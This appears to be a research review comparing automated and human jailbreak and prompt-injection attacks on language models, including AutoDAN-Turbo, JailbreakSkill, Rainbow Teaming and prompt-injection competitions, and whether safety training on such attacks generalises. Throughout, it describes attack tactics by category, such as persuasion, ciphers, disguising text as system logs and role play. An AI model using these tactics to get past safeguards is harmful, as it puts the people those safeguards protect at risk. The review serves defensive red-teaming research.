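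Inventing strategies also didn't help much against the most resistant targets. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Claude 2 and 1.6% of requests to Claude 2.1, compared with 2.0% for plain requests to either model. It did somewhat better on Claude 1, with 14.5% against 5.0% for plain requests. The persuasion attack had failed on the Claude models too, so its list of tactics wasn't the only reason it was weak.

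The ranking reverses when the attacks can't adapt to their target. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, finished persuasion prompts had a higher average ASR on unfamiliar models than finished prompts from AutoDAN-Turbo. They also worked on more of the 200 requests, with at least one prompt succeeding for 76.2% of them on average, compared with 64.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo. This test is more relevant to a team that wants to run a fixed set of prompts on every new model.

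### How much of the library was new?

Liu and colleagues say that AutoDAN-Turbo discovers strategies "from scratch", without human intervention or a predefined set of candidates. The discovered strategy shown on the paper's first page combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. Both techniques are in the 40-technique persuasion taxonomy, though the combination may be new, and the persuasion attack would not have tried it on purpose.

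The overlap is unsurprising because the summariser's instructions include 40 persuasion terms that it may use as names, from logical appeal and authority endorsement to rumours and threats. These appear to be the techniques on Zeng and colleagues' list. The attacker model is also instructed to invent persuasion methods, which steers it towards one family of tactics from the start.

The attacker model isn't given the list of terms directly, and during the warm-up it writes prompts without a list of strategies. The terms enter at the next step, when a summariser that has the list of persuasion techniques compares two prompts for the same request. The prompts usually differ in several ways, and the summariser will more readily pick out a difference that the list names. The difference it picks is added to the library and then used in the attacker model's later instructions.

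Some strategies in the library do lie outside the taxonomy's 40 terms. One, "inferred expectations", implies that the target has always answered such questions. Another, "double bind", offers two options that both lead to the wanted answer, as when a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot whether it would rather reveal the murderer or the motive first. People already used both to influence each other, and the attacker model's training text presumably included them.

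Liu and colleagues checked the summariser in 20 cases by showing people a prompt and asking them to choose the strategy that best described it from several similar ones. With Gemma as the summariser, agreement was good (a kappa of 0.81). The names therefore tend to fit the prompts, but a tactic can be named accurately without being new. To find out how much the 40 terms shaped the library, the team could have rebuilt it without them and compared the results.

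### When the library stops growing

AutoDAN-Turbo's libraries levelled off at a few dozen strategies, although an attacker that devises its own tactics could in theory keep finding new ones for ever. Against Llama 2 7B, the library reached 73 strategies when Gemma wrote the prompts and 56 when Llama 3 70B did.

The size at which the strategy library stops growing seems to depend on the attacker model. The program built a library of 21 strategies while attacking Llama 2 7B. When Llama 2 7B was also the attacker model and the program moved on to seven targets, it added none. Six other attacker models extended the same library to between 23 and 35 strategies. These additions raised the attack success rate by less than five points in every case, so the later strategies contributed much less than the earlier ones.

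The best test of what such a library misses came from adding tactics by hand. In one version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues added seven strategies from academic papers after the program had run for 3,000 iterations without finding anything new. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker model and GPT-4 Turbo as the target, the library grew from 56 strategies to 70 and the ASR rose from 88.5% to 93.4%, about 20 more requests out of 400. On Llama 2 7B, the ASR rose from 34.3% to 39.4%.

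At least four of the seven papers describe ways to disguise the text, using ciphers, text art, encryption or a mixture of languages, none of which is persuasion. The program's library began with a request for persuasion methods, and the program had either stopped producing new strategies before it found these methods or found only weaker versions of them. The library grew by 14 strategies, twice as many as the team put in, which suggests that the program then combined the new strategies with its own.

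When the team added the seven strategies at the start instead, the ASR on GPT-4 Turbo reached only 90.2%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a full library offering more strategies to combine with. That is plausible, but the two versions differ by about 13 requests, and the late addition also gave the program further iterations that the original run may not have had.

The results for the Gemma attacker are less certain because the paper gives two figures for its ASR on GPT-4 Turbo without human strategies, 73.8% in this experiment and 83.8% in the main results. With the seven human strategies added late, the ASR was 81.9%. Adding them therefore raised the ASR by about eight points if the first figure is right, or lowered it by about two if the second is.

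### Starting from a borrowed list and extending it

AutoDAN-Turbo is designed to work without a list of tactics, but it does better when given one. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) start with a borrowed list and let the program extend it when an attack fails. They store each tactic as a "skill", a small file that explains when and how to use it, sometimes with a short script.

The program starts with 16 skills drawn from earlier research. Six change the surface of the text, such as by adding misspellings or mixing languages. Three put the request into a structured format such as code or a table, and seven put it in a different setting, such as role play or a hypothetical. The list includes almost none of the persuasive appeals that Zeng and colleagues studied, so a program guided by it would try quite different attacks from one guided by the persuasion taxonomy.

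In the first stage, the program tries up to ten different skills on each request and stops at the first success. It ranks them by how well they have done on requests in the same risk category, using

average judge score + 0.45 × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the program has tried this skill in the category and N is the number of times it has tried any skill there. Suppose that judge scores run from 0 to 1 and that the program has made 100 attempts in a category. One skill has averaged 0.6 over 40 attempts and another 0.4 over four. Their totals are about 0.75 and 0.88, so the program tries the second skill next. The bonus shrinks as a skill collects attempts, and the ranking then relies more on its record. Skills without any attempts in the category go first.

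Ranking the skills raised the first stage's attack success rate. Across eight target models, the rate was 72.0% on AdvBench and 68.1% on HarmBench, compared with an expected 63.9% and 60.7% for the same skills in random order.

In the second stage, the program collects the requests that no skill has solved and sorts them by risk category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a sample of the failed attempts, looks for a common cause and recommends refining an existing skill, combining two, or discovering a new one. The program then tries the resulting skill on all the unsolved requests in the category.

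The program keeps a new skill if it solves at least one of these requests. A useless skill with a 1% chance of success on each of 100 requests would pass this test 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. The number of accepted skills would therefore be a poor measure of how many good tactics the program had found.

Averaged over five target models, the second stage added 17.5 points to the ASR on AdvBench, which reached 74.2%, and 13.4 points on HarmBench, which reached 67.9%. The main results don't show how much of the gain came from refinements, combinations or discoveries, but Wen and colleagues identified the seven evolved skills that had solved the most new requests. Six of these have version numbers above 1, which suggests that most had been revised at least once.

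One published history shows how discovery and refinement work together. GPT-5.4 had refused 123 requests about fraud and theft, and 16 evolved skills in a row had failed to change that. Most of them had placed the request in a professional document. The analysis concluded that this disguise no longer worked and recommended changing the format of the request instead of the story around it. The first skill to do so succeeded on 7 of 111 requests, and a refined version succeeded on 28 of the 105 it tried.

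Wen and colleagues cite turning a request into an unfinished document as an example of a novel strategy. But three of the original 16 skills already used structured formats, and at least two of those asked the target to complete something. The strategy is arguably a new variant of an existing type, much like the discovered strategy shown for AutoDAN-Turbo. Researchers using dictionary learning also looked for this pattern, in which new jailbreaks reuse the skills of earlier ones.

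### Would more attempts with the old skills have done as well?

The first stage allowed ten queries per request and the full process allowed 30, so some of the 17.5 and 13.4 points must come from the extra attempts. Wen and colleagues tested four other attacks at both limits, which shows the effect of tripling the limit alone. The table gives averages over the same five models.

| Attack | AdvBench, 10 → 30 queries | Gain | HarmBench, 10 → 30 queries | Gain |
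|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% → 74.2% | 17.5 | 54.5% → 67.9% | 13.4 |
| TAP | 62.8% → 75.1% | 12.3 | 39.8% → 51.1% | 11.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% → 57.5% | 16.4 | 45.7% → 63.5% | 17.8 |
| PAIR | 33.2% → 46.5% | 13.3 | 33.2% → 43.5% | 10.3 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.5% → 52.5% | 26.0 | 17.9% → 39.7% | 21.8 |

Every attack gained at least ten points. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside a fictional task or similar scenario. It doesn't develop new tactics between requests, but it gained almost as much as JailbreakSkill on AdvBench and more on HarmBench. So the average gains are no larger than what extra attempts can produce.

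This comparison is a little unfair to JailbreakSkill, which started from a higher ASR and had mostly hard requests left. Of the AdvBench requests still unsolved after ten queries, JailbreakSkill solved 40% in the next 20, compared with 28% for ReNeLLM. On HarmBench, JailbreakSkill solved 29% and ReNeLLM 33%. By this measure, evolution may have helped on AdvBench, but it still has no clear advantage on HarmBench.

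A direct test would have spent the 20 extra queries on the original skills. Six of the 16 were still unused after the first ten queries, and trying them would probably have added little. When Wen and colleagues tried all 16 skills once on every request to eight models, at least one skill succeeded for 72.6% of requests, compared with about 70% for the ten-query stage. But the program could also have reused skills, since a second rewriting with the same skill has different wording and the target's reply varies too.

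Without that test, the formula for repeated attempts gives an upper bound. If ten queries leave a share q of requests unsolved, and two more rounds of ten are as effective as the first, at most 1 − q³ of the requests are solved within 30 queries. The actual share will be lower if some requests are harder than others.

On AdvBench, the original skills succeeded on 13.9% of the requests to GPT-5.4. Repeating them for 30 queries would raise that to at most 1 − 0.861³, or about 36%. JailbreakSkill reached 62.5%, which repetition alone could hardly explain. On the same model, the larger query budget raised JailbreakSkill's success rate by almost 49 points, compared with 9 to 16 points for the other four attacks.

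Another test supports the same conclusion. One evolved skill succeeded on 46.5% of held-out AdvBench requests to GPT-5.4 with a single attempt each. The original skills had succeeded on only 13.9%, even with up to ten tried per request. For this model and benchmark, the program found an effective skill that its borrowed list lacked.

None of the other nine results exceeds its ceiling by a meaningful margin. On HarmBench, for example, JailbreakSkill reached 41% against GPT-5.4, whose ceiling is 61%. Extra attempts could explain these gains, though evolution may still have helped, since the ceilings are generous. GPT-5.4 accounts for more than half of the average gain on AdvBench, and the average gain on the other four models is just under ten points.

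The new skills also came from a more capable model than the rival attacks did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysed the failures and wrote the skills, while the rival methods used the far smaller Qwen2.5 7B to write their prompts. Wen and colleagues expected Claude to refuse to write individual attacks, so they didn't use it for the rivals. The new method averaged less than half a call to Claude per request, but this help may have been decisive, given how much the choice of attacker model mattered for AutoDAN-Turbo.

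Skills that worked on one model didn't always work on another. Wen and colleagues tested the seven most productive skills on two models that weren't used to evolve them. With one attempt per request, the skills' average ASR was 36.2% on the models they came from, 40.6% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 25.6% on GLM 5.2. One skill fell from 44.4% on GPT-5.4 to zero on GLM 5.2, while another rose from 33.9% to 55.4%. Some of the skills therefore exploit quirks of a single target, and a general taxonomy would have little reason to include them.

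The same experiments show that AutoDAN-Turbo's original lead over TAP is not settled. Liu and colleagues found that AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded more than twice as often as TAP, but in the tests by Wen and colleagues, TAP beat it on both benchmarks at both limits. Wen and colleagues gave AutoDAN-Turbo only a short learning phase and a small attacker model, so it had little time to fill its library. A method that learns its own tactics looks much stronger on a large budget than on a small one, so the choice of budget can determine which method a comparison favours.

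TAP, which keeps no library, also did as well as JailbreakSkill on AdvBench with 30 queries. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 78.1% against JailbreakSkill's 51.4%. It needed about 102 calls to its own models per request to write and sort prompts, compared with eight for JailbreakSkill. Still, an attacker can evidently succeed on many requests just by revising each prompt carefully, without naming, storing or inventing a tactic.

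### Counting tactics without a grid

These success rates measure the share of requests for which an attack worked, not how many different tactics the attacker found. A program that invents its own tactics has no fixed set of categories in which to count them. The number of entries in its library is as poor a measure as the length of a list of tactics taken from elsewhere. AutoDAN-Turbo built a larger library with Gemma than with Llama 3 70B, but its ASR on GPT-4 Turbo was lower with Gemma.

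Speciation, an alternative from evolutionary computation, groups solutions by how similar they are. A new prompt joins the nearest group if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts its own. Prompts compete only within their group, so one strong prompt can't take over the collection. Nobody has to name the groups beforehand, so the collection can still include prompts that use a tactic no taxonomy contains.

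The groups depend on how the program measures similarity. For example, one prompt might ask the quiz bot to play a teacher reading out the answers to a geography test, a second might ask for the same with a film test, and a third might be a misspelt geography question. Comparing tactics would group the first two prompts, while comparing topics would group the first and third.

Common measures of similarity between prompts tend to reflect their topic more than their tactics. When Liu and colleagues compared the embeddings of AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts, the average similarity was 0.67 between prompts for the same request and 0.33 between prompts for different requests. Grouping prompts at a similarity threshold of 0.5 would therefore tend to produce one group per request, whatever tactics the prompts used. Damianakis and Psounis instructed the embedding model to represent how a prompt is built,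 but this only partly solves the problem.

The threshold also determines the number of groups, as it does for WildTeaming's clusters. Finding more groups therefore isn't evidence of more variety unless the measure and the threshold stay the same. Even then, the new groups may differ only in subject.

It is more useful to know whether a group solves requests that the others can't. Wen and colleagues checked this for their 16 original skills by trying each one once on every request. On an average target, about seven skills on AdvBench and eleven on HarmBench each solved at least one request that the other 15 missed. Some of these successes must be luck, since each skill had only one attempt per request. Repeating the attempts would show which skills can solve requests that the rest can't.

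## What do human attackers find that taxonomy-guided search misses?

In two comparisons, human attackers did better than automated ones against the same targets. Neither included an automated attacker that works through a taxonomy of tactics, as Rainbow Teaming and the persuasion attack do, so both comparisons provide only indirect evidence of what a taxonomy misses.

### Professional red-teamers against six automated attacks

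In the older comparison, a jailbreak study titled *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defences for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on 240 HarmBench requests. Most of the human attackers had red-teamed at least three leading models before those models were released. They used an ordinary chat window and had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first person got only part of an answer, a second started afresh, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected the result. A jailbreak counted only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted it.

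The six automated attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and a zero-shot attack, in which a language model writes prompts without examples to copy. PAIR comes closest to using a taxonomy, since its published version starts from three tactics. To give the automated attacks the best chance, the team counted a request as jailbroken if any of the six succeeded. People still had a higher ASR on the three open defences, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points, which is 47 to 157 more of the 240 requests. People reached 70.4% on the fourth defence, a closed system called CYGNET. Its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but under different conditions.

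The automated results were a poor guide to which defence was safer. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, a related defence, but human attackers broke CYGNET more often.

An obvious explanation for the gap is that people could send as many messages as they liked, while all six programs had to succeed with a single prompt. Of the successful human jailbreaks, 91.6% took more than one turn, but that doesn't show that the extra turns were necessary. A jailbreak that worked after someone rephrased a refused request in the same chat would count as multi-turn, although PAIR can do much the same by trying again in a new conversation. Li and colleagues suggest limiting people to one message in future work, which would show whether they needed the extra turns.

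The human attackers also worked from a list, so their strong results aren't evidence against using lists. Scale AI, where most of the team worked, had built up a set of jailbreak tactics over dozens of commercial projects, and its red-teamers used this set to develop their attacks. One tactic leads the model gradually towards the request, which takes more than one message. Another is to ask directly. Both worked against all four defences, as did obfuscation.

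A second experiment suggests that persistence can't make up for a lack of expertise. It tested a model from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The red-teamers, who had no technical training in the field, spent 240 hours on 43 questions, with no time limit on any of them. They beat the six programs combined by 25.6 points, or 11 questions, but their ASR was lower than in any of the HarmBench tests. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments directly because the questions and grading differed.

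### A prize competition on 29 shared scenarios

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The ASRs originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but attackers that could adapt to them exceeded 90% in most cases. Only the prompt-injection tests compare people directly with a program, so the figures below apply to prompt injection, not jailbreaking.

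More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Competitors wrote text for an agent to come across, watched its reasoning and tool use, and tried again. Shorter successful texts earned more points. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell competitors that some challenges included a defence.

The program used MAP-Elites, as Rainbow Teaming does, but its grid sorted texts by length and diversity instead of by tactic. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The program ran once per scenario, with up to 800 queries. The table shows the results on the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted.

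| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All competitors together | 100% |
| Best competitor who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, one run | 69% |

The gap between the human attackers' 100% and the program's 69% exaggerates the difference in skill, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and one person's success counted for the whole group. Nasr and colleagues expect the program to gain from several runs too, because its results vary a lot. Three independent runs would break at most 1 − 0.31³, or about 97%, of scenarios.

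In some scenarios, very few human submissions worked. Against GPT-5 mini with one of the defences, only 0.2% succeeded. At that rate, 800 submissions have about an 80% chance of including at least one success, whoever wrote them. The paper describes people as more efficient, with the best competitor needing as few as 50 queries, but the query limit in this comparison appears to apply to each person, so 100 people using 50 queries each would make 5,000 attempts in total.

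Comparing the program with individual competitors is fairer, and the gap nearly disappears. Only three competitors tried all 29 scenarios. The best broke about two more scenarios than the program, and the other two competitors broke fewer. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, which probably lowered their individual totals.

The program failed on nine scenarios that at least one person broke. The comparison counts scenarios rather than tactics, so it is unclear whether those people used unusual tactics. The program tried encoded text, several languages, various file formats and messages disguised as system logs. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy among these that was new to the literature or the internet. The people may have used equally familiar tactics with more persistence or better judgement.

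### Possible sources of the human advantage

Human attackers may outperform taxonomy-guided search because they know tactics that the taxonomies omit, or because they can hold a conversation, combine tactics, adapt to a defence, or make more attempts. The table shows how well each study separates these explanations.

| Possible source | Li and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics missing from lists | Not tested, since the people had the list and the programs didn't | Not tested, since the program had no list |
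| Several turns of conversation | Available only to people, but mixed with the other differences | Ruled out, since each attempt was a single text |
| Combining tactics | Hidden, since each jailbreak has one main label | Not measured |
| Adapting to the defence | Not separated from the other differences | Partly limited, since people didn't know about the defences |
| More time, people or pay | Up to three professionals per request | Hundreds of people competing for prizes against one run |

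Neither study isolates a cause, but the competition shows that people can have an advantage without a conversation, at least as a group and for prompt injection. For jailbreaks, Meincke and colleagues tested commitment by having the model answer an easier question first, and their result gives some reason to expect that conversation helps too.

Adapting the search program to a defence helps it succeed. MELON is a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions. The program succeeded against it in 76% of the tests on Llama 3.3 70B when it wasn't designed around MELON, and in 95% when it had full knowledge of how MELON works. The human competitors had no such knowledge, so inside information can't explain their success. On the defences that filter incoming text, the program also received the detector's confidence score as feedback.

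People may still have been better at interpreting what they saw. But for defences that only add or rearrange instructions, Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it, so attackers apparently had little need to invent new ones.

The choice of attacker model may also matter, as it did for AutoDAN-Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so a newer model might close some of the gap with human attackers, even with the same search program.

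To find out what a taxonomy misses, a study would have to give people and a taxonomy-guided program the same targets and the same total number of attempts. Researchers could then label the successful attacks without knowing their source, as the AutoPI study did for its four programs, and allow labels outside the taxonomy.

### What people try against a live defence

The PIAtlas study provides more direct evidence about tactics. Damianakis and Psounis compared the 4,663 benchmark templates with a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The assistant's defences included classifiers and a language-model judge, and competitors could revise their attacks after a failure.

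One benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates and contains almost no obfuscation or social engineering. The third column of the next table is recalculated from the published shares without ASB, to show how much of the difference depends on it. Each figure is the percentage of templates that use a given class.

| Class | All benchmarks | Without ASB | Live competition |
|---|---|---|---|
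| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Most of the apparent gap in social engineering comes from ASB, but the gaps in structural spoofing and obfuscation don't. People in the competition disguised the source of their text (structural spoofing) more than twice as often as the benchmark templates did, and made the text hard to inspect (obfuscation) at least seven times as often.

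The competitors also combined more classes. Adding up the percentages in a column gives the average number of classes per template, which is 1.9 for all the benchmarks, 2.3 without ASB and 3.3 for the competition. A program that uses one taxonomy entry at a time is therefore even further from the competitors' templates than from the median benchmark template, which combines three techniques.

Such combinations didn't necessarily work. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their goal, and the sample includes failures. Competitors may have kept adding tactics because nothing was working. The study also pools different levels of defence and covers only one email assistant, so the setting could account for part of the mix of tactics. To isolate the effect of a live defence, the same people would have to attack the same assistant with and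 without one.

Structural spoofing is still the best candidate for a technique that human attackers use and taxonomies miss. The persuasion taxonomy leaves it out, and apparently so do Rainbow Teaming's attack styles. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 29 earlier taxonomies and labelling schemes in detail, only eight had a category for it, fewer than for any other class. It may be less useful for jailbreaks than for prompt injection, where the attacker's main problem is that the text comes from an untrusted source.

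Automated attackers as well as people found the tactic of imitating system text. The search program in Nasr and colleagues' study disguised texts as system logs without a list of tactics, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning often imitated system instructions. In this case the borrowed lists omit the tactic, but an automated attacker that is free to depart from them can find it.

### What a student challenge added to earlier taxonomies

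If people routinely devise tactics outside the known categories, a group attacking a model should produce some. In the challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 students each had two hours and nine tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden word, make biased statements or bypass rules in its system prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled the conversations by hand, assigning more than one technique where necessary. The conversations contained an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts.

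The resulting taxonomy has seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict, and data poisoning. Giarrusso and colleagues don't claim to have found new attack methods, and they trace most of the entries to earlier work. They report that one entry, writing a request in capital letters so that it resembles an order, raised compliance, and they cite no earlier source for it.

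In another entry, the attacker claims that the model has granted the same request before. This is close to "inferred expectations", a strategy in AutoDAN-Turbo's library.

Human attackers therefore mainly add a wider range of techniques. Cognitive overload, for example, covers distracting side tasks, requests divided into parts and very long prompts. It has no clear counterpart in either the persuasion taxonomy or Rainbow Teaming's list. However, researchers had already documented such methods, so a team could have added it to a list without the students' attacks.

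The students found no new family of attacks, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. They came from one course, spent 96 hours in total and attacked a single model with 7 billion parameters. If familiar tactics were enough, they may have had no reason to invent new ones. The challenge also included no automated attacker, so it can't show which of the students' attacks one would have missed.

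### How instructions shape a red-teaming exercise

A list can also influence people if organisers give it to them or suggest some of its entries. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed the instructions used in past work, then ran simulations in which a language model followed different instructions.

The review covers 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. It identifies thirteen ways they differ, including how specific the target is, how long the instructions are, and whether they include examples or definitions of harm. One exercise told people little more than to make the AI misbehave, while others named a risk area and divided it into subcategories. Instructions for people often suggested topics and attack strategies and listed prohibited actions, while instructions for programs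 usually assigned a role and fixed the output format.

This variety makes results hard to compare, especially since some reports don't publish their instructions. Samvelyan and colleagues, for instance, withheld theirs to prevent misuse. But the review doesn't show that instructions narrowed what people found. The exercises also differed in their targets, participants, time limits and rewards.

The simulations keep those conditions fixed but involve no people. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human attackers and had a language model revise them into 45 versions, covering three areas of harm (to autonomy, physical safety and psychological health) at three levels of detail each. The same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them with PAIR. The team then sent the attacks to five open models and got 20,812 usable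 results.

On average, 18.3% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only a broad area of harm, 16.1% when they named a subcategory, and 17.3% when they named one specific harm. The paper concludes that the broadest and most specific instructions work better than those in between. However, the success rate rose again at the most specific level only for psychological harm. For the other two areas, it fell with each increase in detail.

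Instructions with worked examples had an ASR of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that explicitly defined harm had a lower ASR than those that didn't, 15.1% compared with 18.7%. These differences are less certain than they may appear from 20,812 results, because the examples and definitions belonged to the original five sets of instructions, and any other difference between those five texts could have produced the same pattern. Short and long instructions also had higher ASRs than medium ones, but Feffer and colleagues measured length after the revisions instead of assigning it.

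The study estimated how much the odds of success typically shift from one setting to another. Changing the area of harm shifted them by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model by about 1.31. Both estimates are rough because the study covered only three areas and five models, but they support the paper's practical advice to publish the instructions with the results. Feffer and colleagues also point out that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't cover.

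Whether a list of tactics narrows the range of attacks people try remains untested. The simulations varied the harm named in the instructions and measured how often attacks succeeded. They did not vary a list of tactics or measure how much the attacks differed. Worked examples, the nearest equivalent to such a list, were associated with more success. That could happen even if the attacker tried fewer ideas, since Zymet and colleagues' aggressive setting also produced more successes but less variety.

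## Do models trained on taxonomy-generated attacks resist other attacks?

Developers collect successful attacks mainly to train models to withstand them. They pair each prompt with a safe answer, usually a refusal, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. In the bookshop example, they might pair the prompt to speak as a retired detective with a refusal to name the murderer.

From that pair, a model could learn to protect the ending however someone asks for it, or it could learn to be wary of retired detectives. Even a thousand rewordings of the detective prompt would fit both lessons equally well, but a prompt that uses flattery or misspellings fits only the first. Developers therefore want attacks that differ in tactic as well as wording.

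Diverse attacks to train on are scarce. OpenAI's announcement of its attacker model, *GPT‑Red* (2026), says that human red-teaming can't produce the volume and diversity of attacks that training needs. OpenAI's earlier post *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that automated red-teaming often repeats known strategies or produces novel attacks that don't work. Public training data is also narrow. *WildTeaming at Scale* looked for tactics in 500 prompts from each of three safety datasets and found 66 to 84 clusters of tactics per dataset, with about two tactics per prompt. Real users' jailbreak attempts contained more than six per prompt.

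### Fine-tuning on Rainbow Teaming prompts

In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues tested this kind of training on Llama 2 7B, a model now several generations old. They ran their search 15 times, producing an archive of 100 prompts each time. They trained the model on 12 of the archives, paired with refusals written by Llama 2 70B, and tested it on the other three.

| Test | Judge | ASR before training | ASR after training |
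|---|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts | GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| 300 held-out prompts | Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR on JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |
| New Rainbow Teaming search | GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |

After training, only about one of the 300 held-out prompts still worked, according to GPT-4. But these prompts differed from the training prompts only in wording. The model had trained on twelve prompts for each of the 100 cells and was tested on three more per cell, generated by the same mutator using the same ten attack styles. All 15 searches that produced the prompts had targeted the original model, so none of the test prompts were adapted to what the training had changed.

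The new search attacked the fine-tuned model, so it could drop prompts that no longer worked and build on any that did. After 2,000 rounds, it had a working prompt in 39 of the 100 cells. This is a better test of robustness than the held-out prompts, which show only that the old attacks had stopped working, because a real attacker can also respond to a refusal by trying something else.

Both the 92% before training and the 39% after it include only prompts that survived selection, so they are comparable and the improvement is real. But the new search used the same ten styles as the old one, so it tested whether the model could resist an attacker who adapts within that list. An attacker with other tactics might have done better.

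Tests of prompt-injection defences show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind ASPIRE) tested seven defences on the small open model Qwen3-4B. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Part of that gap arises because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones, which took more resources to run, used 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable.

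### Why PAIR's fall to zero shows little

Samvelyan and colleagues present the fall in PAIR's success rate from 14% to 0% as evidence that the training also protects against attacks unlike those in the data. PAIR is a different program from the one that generated the training attacks, and its requests came from JailbreakBench, so the test covers more than reworded training attacks.

However, PAIR was already a weak attack on this model. Before training, Llama Guard counted 14 successful jailbreaks and the benchmark's own classifier counted one. For the trained model, Samvelyan and colleagues report only Llama Guard's count. If the stricter classifier was right, only one jailbreak succeeded before training, and a fall from one to zero could easily be due to chance.

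PAIR's starting tactics also overlap with the training data, since both include role play and appeals to authority. A tactic missing from the grid, such as a cipher or a gradual approach over several turns, would have been a harder test of transfer.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Every training example in the Rainbow Teaming experiment was an attack followed by a refusal. A model could therefore do well on the held-out prompts by refusing any request with role play or odd spelling, even a harmless one.

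Samvelyan and colleagues checked for side effects with two standard tests and found little change. The score on school-level maths problems fell from 22.4% to 21.9%, and the score on multiple-choice exam questions fell from 41.2% to 40.5%. A reward model's rating of helpfulness fell by half a percentage point. They attribute this drop to training on attacks alone and expect that adding ordinary helpful examples would prevent it. But few maths problems or exam questions look like jailbreaks, so the two tests are unlikely to reveal whether a model has started to refuse harmless role play.

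The WildTeaming researchers designed their training data to prevent this problem. It contains 262,000 prompt-response pairs of four kinds, which the next table illustrates with the bookshop's chatbot.

| | Request it should refuse | Request it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | How does the novel end? | How many chapters does the novel have? |
| Disguised | Speaking as a retired detective, who did it? | Speaking as a retired detective, which novel should I read next? |

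The harmless prompts in the bottom right cell matter most here. The program wrote them by applying the tactics it used on harmful requests to harmless ones. They teach the model not to refuse a request just because it includes a persona.

The researchers trained models on a general set of instructions mixed with different amounts of this data. They report that a model needed all four kinds to refuse harmful requests reliably without also refusing harmless ones. As they added more safety data, models gradually got better at handling both plain and disguised requests, and performance on more than 15 other tests didn't drop.

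Training on either plain or disguised requests alone also made models safer against the other kind, but training on both protected them best. Models can therefore gain some resistance to jailbreaks without a list of tactics. To measure what a taxonomy contributes, a team should compare its model with one trained on plain refusals, as well as with the untrained model.

The results on the amount of data don't show whether a long list of tactics is better than a short one. A larger sample of the WildTeaming data contains more examples and probably more tactics, and either could explain the improvement. The dictionary-learning study of jailbreaks held the amount of data constant, so it is better evidence that variety itself helps.

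### What happened after training on two templates

If variety helps, training on narrow data should leave gaps in a model's defenses. The most striking evidence is He and colleagues' pilot experiment on prompt injection, which Damianakis and Psounis cite to argue for measuring coverage. He and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B agent on a set of fixed attacks plus new ones from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer earned a reward whenever the agent carried out both the injected task and the user's own task. It earned nothing extra for trying a second approach once one worked, and its attacks clustered on two templates.

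After this training, the ASR of InjecAgent, one family of attacks the agent hadn't seen, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. He and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to recognise the two templates rather than to ignore planted instructions in general.

The same paper gives averages over all the unseen fixed attacks, and these support the opposite conclusion. The next table shows these averages, the ASR of an adaptive search, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without an attack. In the last row, the agent also learns to reason about whether its next action serves the user's task.

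| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, unseen fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Trained on attacks | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| Trained on attacks, with reasoning | 54.6% | 4.2% | 27.5% |

Training on the narrow data lowered the average ASR of unseen attacks by almost 14 points, and the adaptive search also succeeded less often. InjecAgent was an exception, so narrow training can leave a particular weakness in place, or even worsen it, while the average improves. Part of the average improvement may come from a loss of ability, since the trained agent completed 12 fewer of 97 ordinary tasks, and an agent that completes fewer tasks will carry out fewer injected ones too.

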